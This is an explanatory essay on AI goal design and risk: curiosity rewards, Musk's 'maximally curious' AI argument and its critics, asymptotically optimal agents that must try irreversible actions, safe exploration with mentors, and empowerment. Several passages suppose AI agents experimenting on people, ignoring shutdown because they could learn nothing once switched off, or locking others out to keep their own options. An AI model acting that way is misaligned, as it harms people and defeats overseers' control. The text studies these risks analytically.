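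An agent that kept people as a source of information might keep only some of them, because much of what eight billion people know overlaps. It could get most of that knowledge from a small sample of people chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Even they might not live freely, since the agent would have reason to prevent them from building a rival.

Living people are also poor records, because they forget, change their minds and die, and their grandchildren remember little of what they knew. An agent that wanted to know what humans were like in a particular year would do better to copy their writings and scan their brains once, if it could, than to keep their descendants alive for a million years. It would have a reason to keep humans alive only if it expected them to go on doing things that it wanted to know about and couldn't work out from the scans.

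## Agents that value discovery for its own sake

A maximizing agent that keeps a reef or some people only for what they can teach it about paperclips will have no reason to keep them once it knows enough about paperclips. An agent whose final goal was discovery would value any finding, whether or not it helped with anything else. Some prominent people in AI want to build such an agent, partly because they expect it to be safe to live with.

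A machine can't maximize "discovery" until somebody says what counts as one and how much each is worth. Researchers have tried three main answers.

### Three ways to score a discovery

An agent rewarded for **prediction error** guesses what it will observe next, and the worse its guess, the larger its reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, used this reward in his first systems. The idea is that an agent makes its worst mistakes where it has the most to learn. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, calls this optimistic, because it assumes that the agent will get better at predicting whatever it now predicts badly. This fails for a screen of random noise, because the agent never gets better at predicting the noise and so keeps earning reward for watching it.

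**Compression progress.** Schmidhuber's later agent stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode the record. Its reward is the number of bits each shorter encoding saves. Newton's law of gravity, for example, takes only a few symbols to write down but greatly shortens any long record of falling apples. The agent gets no reward for noise, which can't be shortened, or for a dark room, whose record is already as short as it can be. It is rewarded only for finding patterns that are new to it and within its ability to find.

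**Information gain.** The agent gives each possible explanation of the world a probability and revises these probabilities after every observation. Its reward is the size of the revision, which is the sum over all explanations of

new probability × log₂(new probability ÷ old probability).

Schmidhuber dates his own version of this reward to 1995. From 2011 on, Laurent Orseau took the idea further with knowledge-seeking agents, which are ideal reasoners like AIXI except that their only goal is to find out which world they are in.

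The table compares the three rewards for an agent that watches something for 1,000 rounds. The odd coin comes up heads in either 80% or 20% of tosses, and the agent starts out thinking both equally likely. The agent in the compression column spots the pattern only at the end and then re-encodes its whole record.

| What the agent watches | Prediction error | Compression progress | Information gain |
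|---|---|---|---|
| A blank wall | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| A coin it knows to be fair | 1,000 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The odd coin | 723 bits | 277 bits | 1 bit |

An agent that tried to maximize its total prediction error would make as many fair coins as it could, because the result of each flip is unpredictable. It could destroy a reef to get material for more coins.

Rewarding compression progress avoids that mistake but creates other problems. If the agent recorded a million tosses of the odd coin before it looked for the pattern, it would earn about 278,000 bits instead of 277. It could therefore increase its reward by collecting dull data and delaying the analysis. It could also set itself puzzles. Schmidhuber points out that the digits of pi look random to a simple statistical learner, although a very short program can produce them all. If one part of an agent filled a million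 bits of memory using a 100-bit program, another part could earn 999,900 bits by working out the program. In a system that Schmidhuber built in 1997, two programs proposed computational experiments to each other and bet on the results. An agent that got its discoveries this way would need computers and electricity, but it would not need reefs to study.

Trivial facts count as much toward information gain as deep ones. A tonne of sand contains roughly a billion grains. Describing where each one lies, to one part in a thousand in each direction, takes about 30 bits a grain, or 30 billion bits in total. That is fifteen times the information in a coral genome of a billion letters. An agent that only counted bits would therefore study the sand first, even though a biologist would learn more from the genome.

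### How much there is to learn

There is also a limit to how much information an agent can gain. Its uncertainty at the start is the entropy of its probabilities,

H = the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the worlds it considers possible.

Each observation removes some of this uncertainty on average, but the agent can't remove more than it started with, so its expected gain over all time is at most H, whatever it does. If it considers 1,024 worlds equally likely, it can expect to gain at most 10 bits. An agent that considers infinitely many worlds possible can still have little to learn. If their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, H is only 2 bits.

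So if H is finite, this motive eventually weakens too. An agent that starts with a million bits of uncertainty can have at most a billion rounds in which it expects to gain at least a thousandth of a bit.

H can also be infinite if the probabilities fall slowly enough from one world to the next. Even then, the real world has some probability p, and an agent that becomes certain of it has learned log₂(1/p) bits, which is finite but may be very large.

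An agent could escape the limit if it were rewarded for learning what happens as well as how the world works. Tomorrow's coin toss would then be worth one bit, and so would every toss after it. But this brings back the problem with noise. Orseau's first knowledge-seeking agents assumed a world without chance, so they treated every possible series of tosses as a different world and learned something from each toss. A later version, by Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, allows for chance and gains nothing from a coin it knows to be fair.

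Until the agent has learned all it can from a reef, though, it has a stronger reason than the paperclip maker to be careful. Any new fact about the reef counts towards its goal, even a useless one. Suppose dissecting the reef would reveal 60% of the facts the agent doesn't yet know and destroy the rest, while slow study would reveal 5% of them a year for twenty years. An agent that didn't discount the future would choose slow study, because it would end up with all the facts. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, slow study would be worth 91 and dissection 60, so the agent would still choose slow study. At 0.9, slow study would be worth only 44, and the agent would dissect the reef.

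After twenty years of slow study, even the patient agent would have nothing more to learn from the reef. Schmidhuber calls data "holy" and tells designers never to throw it away, but he means the agent's recordings, which can outlast the reef.

### Why a curious machine might like people

Schmidhuber thinks curiosity will make advanced AIs friendly, at least for a time. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he says that until they understand life and civilisation, "they will be super interested in us and their origins".

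Elon Musk made a similar argument on 14 July 2023, when he presented his new company, xAI. He said that a "maximally curious" and truth-seeking AI would probably be the safest kind, because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reports that he added that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than people.

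Musk still held this view three years later. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), recorded in July, he said of a truth-seeking, curious AI, "I think it will foster humanity." He also wanted to make sure AI cares about people, so he wasn't relying on curiosity alone.

Musk repeated the argument on a podcast by his biographer Walter Isaacson, which *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026) previewed before its 20 October premiere. In the Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk says a curious AI would find a human society spread over several planets far richer in information than a dead universe. Asked whether AI would want to rule people, he replies that it may not care. He compares people to chimpanzees in a nature reserve (a forest in 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言*, 2026), whose daily lives nobody bothers to manage.

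An agent's desire to learn protects people only if the agent learns more from them than from other uses of the same resources, learns best by leaving them free, and stays interested in them. Training must also produce the kind of curiosity that the agent's makers intended.

### Where the curiosity would come from

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would become curious by itself. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they describe human curiosity as one way of getting a mind to investigate things before it knows whether they will be useful. A different mind could notice that strange noises and discoloured patches of ground have sometimes been worth checking, estimate how often, and check them accordingly, without enjoying it. Yudkowsky and Soares do allow that language models might come to want some useful habits for their own sake, as people did.

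They also think that a machine might replace its curiosity drive with such a calculation, which is less convincing. In the same essay, a machine that wants titanium cubes refuses to become one that wants happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By that reasoning, a machine that valued discovery for its own sake would refuse to become one that explored only when that was useful, because it would then discover less. It would give up its curiosity only if it saw curiosity as a habit that served some other goal.

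Designers may have a practical reason to build curiosity into a machine. Schmidhuber argues that a sufficiently general learner could work out on its own that exploring helps, but this might take an enormous amount of computing time, especially when rewards are rare. He says that in his experiments, adding curiosity rewards could help the learner collect ordinary rewards faster. Curious machines are therefore a realistic prospect. But designers who add curiosity for this reason want it to serve some other goal, while Musk's argument depends on the machine caring about discovery itself.

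### What else could teach the agent as much

Musk compared people with planets and asteroids as they are now. An agent able to rearrange matter would also compare people with everything it could build. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares test Musk's reasoning on an AI that loves symmetry. People have symmetrical bodies and make a lot of car wheels, but the AI could arrange the same atoms much more symmetrically. They think an AI that loved truth would likewise find better uses for the atoms than keeping people around to talk to. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they say an AI looking for fascinating minds could build more fascinating ones than ours.

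The objection is weaker for discovery than for symmetry. The AI that values symmetry can make its best object repeatedly, and each copy is worth as much as the first. An agent that values discovery learns less each time it repeats its best experiment, so it should spread its effort over many subjects.

Suppose that spending r units of resources on a subject teaches the agent a × log(1 + r), where a measures how rewarding the subject is. A thousand subjects have a = 100, and one more subject, people, has a = 1. The agent should ignore people until it has spent 99 units on each of the other subjects, or 99,000 units in all. If it had ten million units, it should spend about 99 on people.

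People therefore don't have to be the most interesting thing the agent could make. With enough resources, it would get to them even if a thousand other subjects were each a hundred times more rewarding. If Christiano is right about how little an AI would gain by killing everyone, a faint interest in people could outweigh that gain. But the interest would have to be in living people, and the agent could just as well use the 99 units in the example to build laboratories.

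### What studying people would involve

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander replies to Musk that biologists' curiosity "rarely ends well for the fruit flies" they study. He suggests that a curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness. It might also be interested in both, and let half of humanity flourish while making the other half suffer as a control group. Or it might keep people in tanks and poke at them to see what happened.

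The control group follows standard statistical practice. By assigning people to two groups at random, an experimenter can tell what makes some of them happier, which is hard to do just by watching. For a given number of people, the comparison is usually most precise when the groups are the same size.

The experimenter would need only a small fraction of humanity, though. Comparing two groups of 20,000 people gives a typical error of about 1% of the normal variation between people. Two groups of four billion would reduce that to about 0.002%, but few questions need that much precision.

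Alexander also doubts that the agent would need a human society. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then run simulations. The simulated people might be as crude as the citizens in the computer game *SimCity*, who have little more than preferences about traffic.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even an AI that needed living people would keep them in whatever way used the fewest resources. They compare this to egg farming. Hens are still the most efficient way people have found to make eggs, so people keep them in factory farms and breed them to lay faster than their ancestors did. Conditions improve when someone with power cares about the hens, but people can want cheap eggs without caring about hens. An AI could similarly breed people for whatever it found most instructive about them.

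The best reply is that some facts about people exist only while they are free. An agent that interferes with a civilization can't find out what that civilization does when left alone. If the agent wanted to see what people would make of several planets, as Musk suggests, it would have to let them try. It might even have to hide, because people would behave differently if they knew something much cleverer was watching them.

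This gives a curious agent a reason to leave some people alone. But the reason applies only to questions about undisturbed societies, and an agent with other questions could answer them by experimenting on other people. It also gives the agent no reason to relieve any suffering it sees, since intervening would spoil the observation.

The comparison with chimpanzees is even less reassuring, because even in a reserve, chimpanzees live where people allow them to. In an earlier interview, quoted in Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk used apes as a warning, saying that once humans became more intelligent than the other primates, humans drove them into "a very small habitat", so few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain.

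Musk's comparison with chimpanzees also relies on a motive other than curiosity. Most people leave chimpanzees alone because they have no particular interest in them, while the people most curious about chimpanzees have kept some of them in laboratories. An AI that didn't care about people wouldn't experiment on them, but it wouldn't protect their habitat either. A curious AI might protect the habitat but interfere with the people living in it. Musk's argument therefore requires an AI that is curious enough to preserve people but not so curious that it interferes with them.

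On 1 December 2026, Musk suggested that AI could maximize the overall freedom of action of all humanity, according to a translation of another interview in 虎嗅网's second *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). That goal has its own difficulties, but an AI that pursued it would not have to find people interesting.

### When the agent has understood people

Schmidhuber's own theory predicts that the interest will fade. He defines how interesting something is by how quickly an observer gets better at compressing it, so a pattern stops being interesting once the observer has fully learned it. For example, a listener who has just heard a song ten times in a row would rather hear a different one. In the 2017 interview, he says he expects AIs to be fascinated by people only while they don't understand them.

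How long an agent would take to learn everything about people depends on how fast it learns. If people held 10¹⁵ bits of information and the agent learned half of what remained each year, it would have less than one bit left to learn after 50 years. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of scientists who have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to other experiments, such as testing how long a rat will struggle before it drowns.

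People might stay interesting longer than rats because they keep producing new songs, theories and quarrels. But an agent that understood how people write songs would learn little from the next one. Any notes it couldn't predict would mostly be noise, which it would have no reason to value. People could keep the agent interested only by developing new ways of thinking roughly as fast as it worked out the old ones. That is hard to believe if digital intelligence comes to exceed biological intelligence a millionfold, as Musk himself expects.

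An agent that wanted every possible fact would take much longer to finish. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms. If each had 100 bits of facts to discover, an agent that learned 10⁴⁰ bits a year would need a trillion years. But it would have no special interest in people, because an atom in a rock would count as much as one in a person.

Schmidhuber doesn't think people need AIs to stay interested in them. In the long run, he expects AIs to be interested mostly in one another and to go where the resources are. He says there is "a billion times more sunlight in space than here", which is about right, since the Earth catches roughly one part in two billion of the sun's light. He expects most AIs to move far away and have very little to do with people. He adds that people are much smarter than frogs but don't want to exterminate them, and that there are still plenty of frogs.

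This makes a deliberate war against humanity seem less likely. An AI that cared mainly about other AIs would gain little by hunting people down, and it would give up only about half a billionth of the sun's light by leaving the Earth its share. But an agent that moved out to collect sunlight might still block the Earth's share, as in Soares's example of a machine that encloses the sun. It would do this if it valued that share more than anything on Earth. It would also have to begin its expansion here, using the Earth's materials.

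The comparison with frogs isn't entirely reassuring either. As Schmidhuber concedes, people have accidentally exterminated many species, including some they never knew existed. They destroyed those species while pursuing other things, without having to dislike them.

He has also given a reason to doubt that curious AIs would dominate. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he predicts that people will build AIs with many different goals, often in conflict with those of humans. He expects physics and the available resources to determine which goals help an AI multiply and become dominant. An AI that left a planet unused because it liked to watch its inhabitants would be at a disadvantage in this competition, at least while resources were scarce, and its curiosity would not protect the inhabitants if another AI took the planet.

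### Training a machine to be curious

Musk's plan also requires developers to give an AI the kind of curiosity they want, which is difficult because they mostly shape a system's goals by rewarding its behaviour. Alexander imagines an AI that gets a reward whenever it acts curious. It uncovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to Neptune's icy moons, and passes every test of curiosity its makers can think of. Several goals could explain this behaviour.

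An AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, because no atoms would be left there whose positions it didn't know. This goal is close to information gain, but it penalizes the agent for not knowing, so the agent can reduce the penalty by removing things it hasn't studied. An agent rewarded for learning gets nothing for removing them.

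The AI might instead be curious only about things that already exist. It would have no interest in what future children might do, and it might forbid people to have children because new people would complicate what it was trying to understand. Or it might value complexity but define it so that random noise counts as more complex than people, and eventually replace people with noise.

These examples show possible outcomes but not how likely they are. Developers could test for some of them by giving the AI a noise machine to see whether it loses interest, or a rare animal to see whether it studies the animal without harming it. But a weak system might spare the animal because its makers were watching, or because it had no better way to learn. Developers also can't safely test what the system would do once it could take the solar system apart.

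Developers could also use the formula for information gain as the reward, which would remove the problem with noise. The trained system might still learn to pursue something that was only correlated with information gain during training. If it did adopt the formula as its goal, it would still gather trivial information, for example by counting grains of sand.

Musk prefers curiosity partly because anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use. Alexander sympathizes, but replies that anyone who makes an AI maximally curious has also chosen its goal, and can't undo the choice. He would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could order it to be curious, and then to stop if it began to dissect people. An AI that cared only about discovery would have reason to ignore him, because it could learn nothing once switched off.

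## Agents built to try everything

An agent that explores to make paperclips, or because it values discovery, can stop once it expects to gain too little from the next trial. Some theorists have asked for a guarantee that an agent will eventually act well in whatever world it finds itself in. To meet that guarantee, an agent has to keep testing plans it expects to fail, including plans whose effects nobody can undo.

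### Optimal from where it stands

Lattimore and Hutter call this guarantee asymptotic optimality. At every step, they compare the value of what the agent will do from then on with the value of the best possible plan from the same position. Future rewards are discounted, and values are scaled so that earning the highest reward in every round has a value of 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the two values shrinks to zero in every computable world. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap since the start shrinks to zero, so it can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare. For example, an agent that blundered at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever would blunder only 1,000 times in the first million steps.

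The comparison starts from where the agent is now, not from where it could have been. If the agent jumps into a pit it can't leave, where every action gives a reward of 0, it still counts as optimal, because no agent could do better there.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent without randomness can be strongly optimal. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing an inferior action for long stretches, because each stretch would lose a fixed share of its value. But as in the proof about AIXI, another world could look the same and give a reward of 1 forever after such a stretch, and an agent that follows a fixed rule would never discover that reward.

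An agent that acts partly at random can escape this problem. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, give the example of exploring with probability 1/t at step t. Such an agent would explore about 14 times in the first million steps and 7 more times by the billionth, and it would never stop exploring. Even this isn't enough in every world. If some opportunity came up only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent would take it about once on average, however long it ran, and might never take it.

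The agents that do succeed choose their explorations less blindly. One uses Thompson sampling, a method first developed for bandit problems. It draws a possible world at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then draws again. The true world always keeps some probability, so the agent never stops drawing it. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap goes to zero. Another agent, BayesExp, explores for an extended period whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which it lowers over time. It is weakly optimal if how far it looks ahead doesn't grow too quickly as it ages.

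The 2019 paper introduced Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), which is strongly optimal if the distance it looks ahead stays bounded. Inq considers expeditions of every length and is more likely to explore when it expects to gain more information. At each step, it decides again whether to continue. For a ten-step expedition, the chance of choosing each step is at most 1 in 1,100, so the chance of choosing all ten in a row is at most about 4 in 10³¹. The proof requires only that this chance be above zero, and it puts no limit on how long Inq may take.

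Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent that learns to predict its own rewards without modelling the world. It takes random actions at a fixed rate forever. At a rate of 1%, it would make about 10,000 random choices in every million steps. With suitable settings, it can come within any chosen margin of the best possible value, provided that the true pattern of its rewards is among the possibilities it considers.

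### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

Leike pointed out in 2016 that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it holds treasure, so in a world with traps, an agent either gets caught or isn't asymptotically optimal. Leike credits this way of putting it to Toby Ord.

Cohen and colleagues later proved a general version. They assumed that the true world contains no heaven, meaning that no course of action has a value that approaches 1. The agent may still get the highest reward infinitely often, but it can't get nearly the highest reward all the time. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event will, with probability 1, happen or become inaccessible.

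An event stays accessible as long as the agent keeps getting real chances to cause it. This requires a recognisable situation that recurs infinitely often and a plan of fixed length that, if followed there, would cause the event with probability greater than some fixed e. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only events that the agent has opportunities to cause during a lasting share of its time.

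To see how the proof works, suppose an agent has set off dynamite in a lagoon at low tide five times, gained nothing, and will never do it again. Each explosion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the reef. Imagine a second world that matches the real one until the sixth explosion and then gives the highest reward forever. The agent will never see a difference between the two worlds, because it never sets off the sixth charge.

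In the second world, the best available value at every low tide is 1. The agent behaves there just as it does in the real world, which has no heaven, so its own value stays some distance below 1. But the second world is computable, so a strongly optimal agent would have to close that gap. The agent therefore can't be strongly optimal if it stops after five explosions, and the same argument rules out stopping after any other number. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to longer plans one step at a time.

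So the agent must carry out the plan infinitely often. After n explosions, the chance that the reef is still alive is at most (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1 in 1,000, this limit is about 37% after a thousand explosions and about 1 in 22,000 after ten thousand, and it approaches zero as the explosions continue.

An asymptotically optimal agent has to try a plan even if it doesn't think the plan is promising. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. Such an agent would have to jump to find out. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous for the rest of his life.

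Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the agent's own destruction. The agent must either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so, which they call being incapacitated. A chess program could lose that ability without harm, but an agent that acts in the real world could hardly lose every means of destroying itself without losing most of its other abilities. They point out that even a pen gives a patient in a mental hospital the capacity for self-destruction.

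### What this would mean for a reef

Cohen and colleagues discuss damage to the agent rather than to its surroundings, but their theorem covers any event, including the death of a reef. If a strongly asymptotically optimal agent acts in a world without heaven, it seems that either the reef will die or the agent will lose its chances to kill it. The same inference applies to a forest or a human population.

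The theorem also covers good events, so the agent will build a breakwater to protect the reef unless it loses the ability to do so. But it can still try dynamite afterward, and if that kills the reef, the agent can't bring it back. An agent that tries everything will do reversible things many times, but a single irreversible action has a permanent effect.

The reef could still survive if the agent destroys itself first. Suppose that in each round of trials the agent has a 1% chance of killing the reef and a 3% chance of destroying itself, and never does both at once. The reef then has a 3 in 4 chance of outlasting the agent.

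Other people could also protect the reef, but they would have to keep getting better at it. Guards who always stopped 999 of every 1,000 attempts would leave the reef accessible, because the agent would keep a fixed chance of getting through on each attempt. The table compares two sets of guards, assuming that any attempt they fail to stop kills the reef.

| Attempts so far | Reef survives if 1 attempt in 1,000 always gets through | Reef survives if that chance halves after each attempt |
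|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99.8% |

With the second set of guards, the reef would have a 99.8% chance of surviving even if the agent kept trying forever. But removing the guards is also an event, so the agent will try to bring it about unless the guards make that inaccessible too.

An agent's inability to reach people or places doesn't guarantee their safety. The agent might no longer be able to kill people because it has locked them away from everything, including itself. It might be unable to damage one reef because it is trapped elsewhere, after damaging a hundred others on the way.

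### Which agents have to do this

Like AIXI, the paperclip maker can stop exploring when it expects to lose more than it would gain from another trial. If it thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that using dynamite would bring endless paperclips, it can weigh that chance against everything it might lose. An asymptotically optimal agent has to test the possibility, however small the chance.

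Leike describes a bandit problem in which maximizers and Thompson samplers behave very differently. One arm always gives a reward of 0.999. Exactly one of a hundred other arms gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. At a discount factor of 0.99, a maximizer takes the 0.999 every time. A Thompson sampler repeatedly picks an arm that could be the best and acts as if it were, so on average it tries about fifty worthless arms before it finds the best one. If each worthless trial also killed a reef, the maximizer would kill none, but only because searching would lower its expected discounted reward.

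The theorem shows that a designer who wants a guarantee of eventual success in every possible world will get an agent that destroys things by exploring. It doesn't show that maximizing agents in general do this. The result may still matter in practice, because ordinary learning methods explore in a similar way. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours.

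A maximizer isn't always careful either. Plaut and colleagues describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward for ever and another to low reward for ever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. No agent can guarantee a good result. A maximizer will choose whichever action its starting probabilities favour, and if they are wrong it can't correct the mistake.

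### Assuming the danger away

Much of the theory of learning avoids traps by assuming that the world is ergodic, meaning that an agent that acts suitably can get from any state to any other with probability 1. An agent in such a world can always repair its mistakes, so it can safely try everything. Cohen and colleagues object that this assumption rules out the danger by definition, and that methods designed under it may fail catastrophically in a world where it is false.

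Leike uses a milder assumption called recoverability. An agent that switches to the best plan after any run of bad choices must be able to regain most of the value it could have had, and a larger share the later it switches. Under this assumption, and some conditions on how the agent discounts future rewards, a Thompson sampler's average loss per round goes to zero.

The ergodicity and recoverability assumptions have different consequences for a reef. If the world is ergodic and its state includes the reef, somebody could bring the reef back after it died. Recoverability concerns only the agent's reward, so a world can be recoverable for a paperclip maker even if the reef never returns, provided the loss makes little difference to the number of paperclips. A proof that an agent can recover from its mistakes therefore doesn't show that anything else can recover from them.

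Economists and physicists also apply the word "ergodic" to rewards. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) explains that when rewards are non-ergodic, the average over many runs can be a poor guide to what happens in a single long run. Suppose each trial either increases an agent's stock by 50% or cuts it by 40%, with equal probability. After a hundred trials, the expected stock is about 130 times the starting amount. But about six runs in seven end with less than the starting amount, and a run with fifty increases and fifty cuts ends with about half a percent of it. An agent that maximizes its expected stock should make all hundred trials, so it will usually lose most of its stock even though it isn't required to try everything.

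### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a person. Most of the time, Mentee takes the action it expects to earn the most reward. At other times it hands control to the mentor and learns from what the mentor does. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching, either about the world or about the mentor.

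They prove that if Mentee doesn't look further and further ahead as it ages, the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor would. The first result holds because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can't forever expect to learn a substantial amount from the mentor.

They tested Mentee in a simulated world of 100 squares. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever, so an explorer that stepped onto ten unknown squares would have an 11% chance of avoiding every trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and three other agents, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. The three other agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about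 6.7% of steps.

The test was easy in one respect, because the mentor knew about every danger. A human mentor might try not to poison a lagoon but not know which chemicals would poison it. Cohen and colleagues also say that Mentee is safe only while exploring. While pursuing reward, it could still reach a disastrous state because it drew the wrong lesson from what it had seen. If the mentor's careful trials showed that ground coral made good paperclips, Mentee would have reason to grind up the reef.

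Plaut and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for an agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. This comparison counts everything the agent loses by being stuck in a pit, whereas asymptotic optimality ignores those losses. The average loss per step still goes to zero, and so does the rate at which the agent asks for help. The guarantee holds even if the agent never sees exactly the same situation twice, but it assumes that what works in one situation usually works in similar ones.

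Learning can be extremely slow, though. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on total loss over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). To cut its average loss to a tenth, the agent needs 10,000 times as many steps when n is 1 and 10²² times as many when n is 10. A reef would take far more than ten numbers to describe, so the proof alone guarantees little in that case.

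*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has nobody to ask but can always decline to act and receive a reward of 0. If it acts, its reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit. Such an agent should be pessimistic about unfamiliar situations and prefer to do nothing in them. But if every situation is very different from anything it knows, it has no safe way to begin exploring, and no method can guarantee that its average loss will go to zero.

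### Measuring irreversible mistakes

Researchers have also measured how often learning machines get stuck. For most robots in training, researchers reset the scene after each attempt, putting any dropped object back on the table. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) tested what happens without these resets. They saved the simulator's exact state, searched for a way back, and counted a situation as irreversible only if the search failed.

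Shaik and Venkataraman trained a simulated robot arm to move objects around a table, placing the targets progressively closer to the edge. The share of test runs that ended with an object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95%, but with resets it stayed at zero. They then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but none stayed out of reach, which shows that the problem was irreversibility and not the difficulty of the task.

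Methods designed to prevent such accidents did little better. *Learning to Undo* (2025), for example, reduces the reward for any action that seems hard to reverse, and backs up when a result is disappointing. Shaik and Venkataraman included it in a navigation test with a trap that pulled a robot in more strongly than the robot could push back. As they enlarged the trap, all the methods they tested that worked without resets got caught more often. A different method, which planned with a learned model of the world, eventually found a way to cross the trap at high speed, but it had got caught while it was still exploring.

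Such tests measure what the robot loses, which is only part of what an outsider might care about. A cup on the floor may be out of the robot's reach but undamaged. A robot could also break the cup and still be able to do its job, and the benchmark might then record no failure.

Other researchers have tried to keep agents within safety limits from the start. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) have the agent consider a set of guesses about how its world works and require its plans to meet the safety limits under every guess. They prove that, under certain conditions, the agent is very likely to stay safe throughout learning, and they report safe exploration in simulation and on a real robot. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a safety bound that holds throughout training if the agent's behaviour is safe at the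 start. That team trained control systems in simulation, then ran them on a real humanoid robot and a small drone without further training.

A high probability of safety over a training run doesn't guarantee safety during endless exploration. The method in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps every trial within its limits with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of updates and δ is a small allowance for failure at each one. If δ is one in a million, the guaranteed probability is 99% for 10,000 updates but falls to zero for a million. An agent that never stopped exploring would need to keep reducing δ, and would presumably need more data for each update.

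All of these limits come from the designers, not from the agent's goal. If the designers required the reef to survive, the agent would have to obey that limit even after it had finished studying coral. Otherwise, it could test explosives in the lagoon without breaking any limit.

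## Agents that keep their own options open

An agent that expects to keep exploring can't list in advance everything it will want to try. Whatever its goal, it therefore has a reason to avoid dead ends and keep many options available. An undamaged reef offers options that a demolished one doesn't, so this seems to be a general reason to leave things intact. How far that reason extends depends on how the agent counts options and whose options it counts.

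### Counting options in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings. Channel capacity is the most information, in bits, that a sender can reliably transmit over a channel. Here the agent's actions are the signal sent, the world is the channel, and the later sensor readings are the signal received. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart within a set number of steps. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as measuring possibility, so options count even if the agent never uses them.

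An agent in a room with 8 places to stand has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If it gains access to the next room, with 8 more places, it has log₂ 16 = 4 bits. It gains the same one bit whether it uses a key or breaks through a neighbour's wall. If it fell into a pit it couldn't leave, it would have log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An agent that maximized empowerment would stay out of pits and get into as many rooms as it could.

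Other people can reduce an agent's empowerment by doing things it can't predict. An agent that can set a switch to either of two positions has 1 bit of empowerment. If a neighbour then flips the switch 11% of the time, the agent's empowerment drops to half a bit, and it can recover the other half by locking the neighbour out.

These results depend on what the sensor records. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the sensor as a choice of which parts of the future state count. In the example with the rooms, the sensor records only the agent's position. If it also recorded whether the wall was intact, an agent without a key could, given enough time, reach 24 states, 8 with the wall intact and 16 with it broken. Breaking the wall would leave only the 16, so the agent would do better to leave it standing.

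An agent faces the same choice with a reef. Suppose it could break the reef into ten blocks and put each in either of two places, giving 1,024 possible arrangements, or 10 bits. If the agent looks far enough ahead to do all this, the intact reef gives it those 1,024 states plus the living reef, which adds log₂(1,025/1,024), or about 0.0014 bits. If demolition takes longer than the agent looks ahead, the intact reef gives it only one state, while having the blocks ready would give it 10 bits. The measure counts only what the agent can determine, so a living reef would add a full bit only if the agent could steer its growth into about a thousand distinguishable forms, and it has little control over how a wild reef grows.

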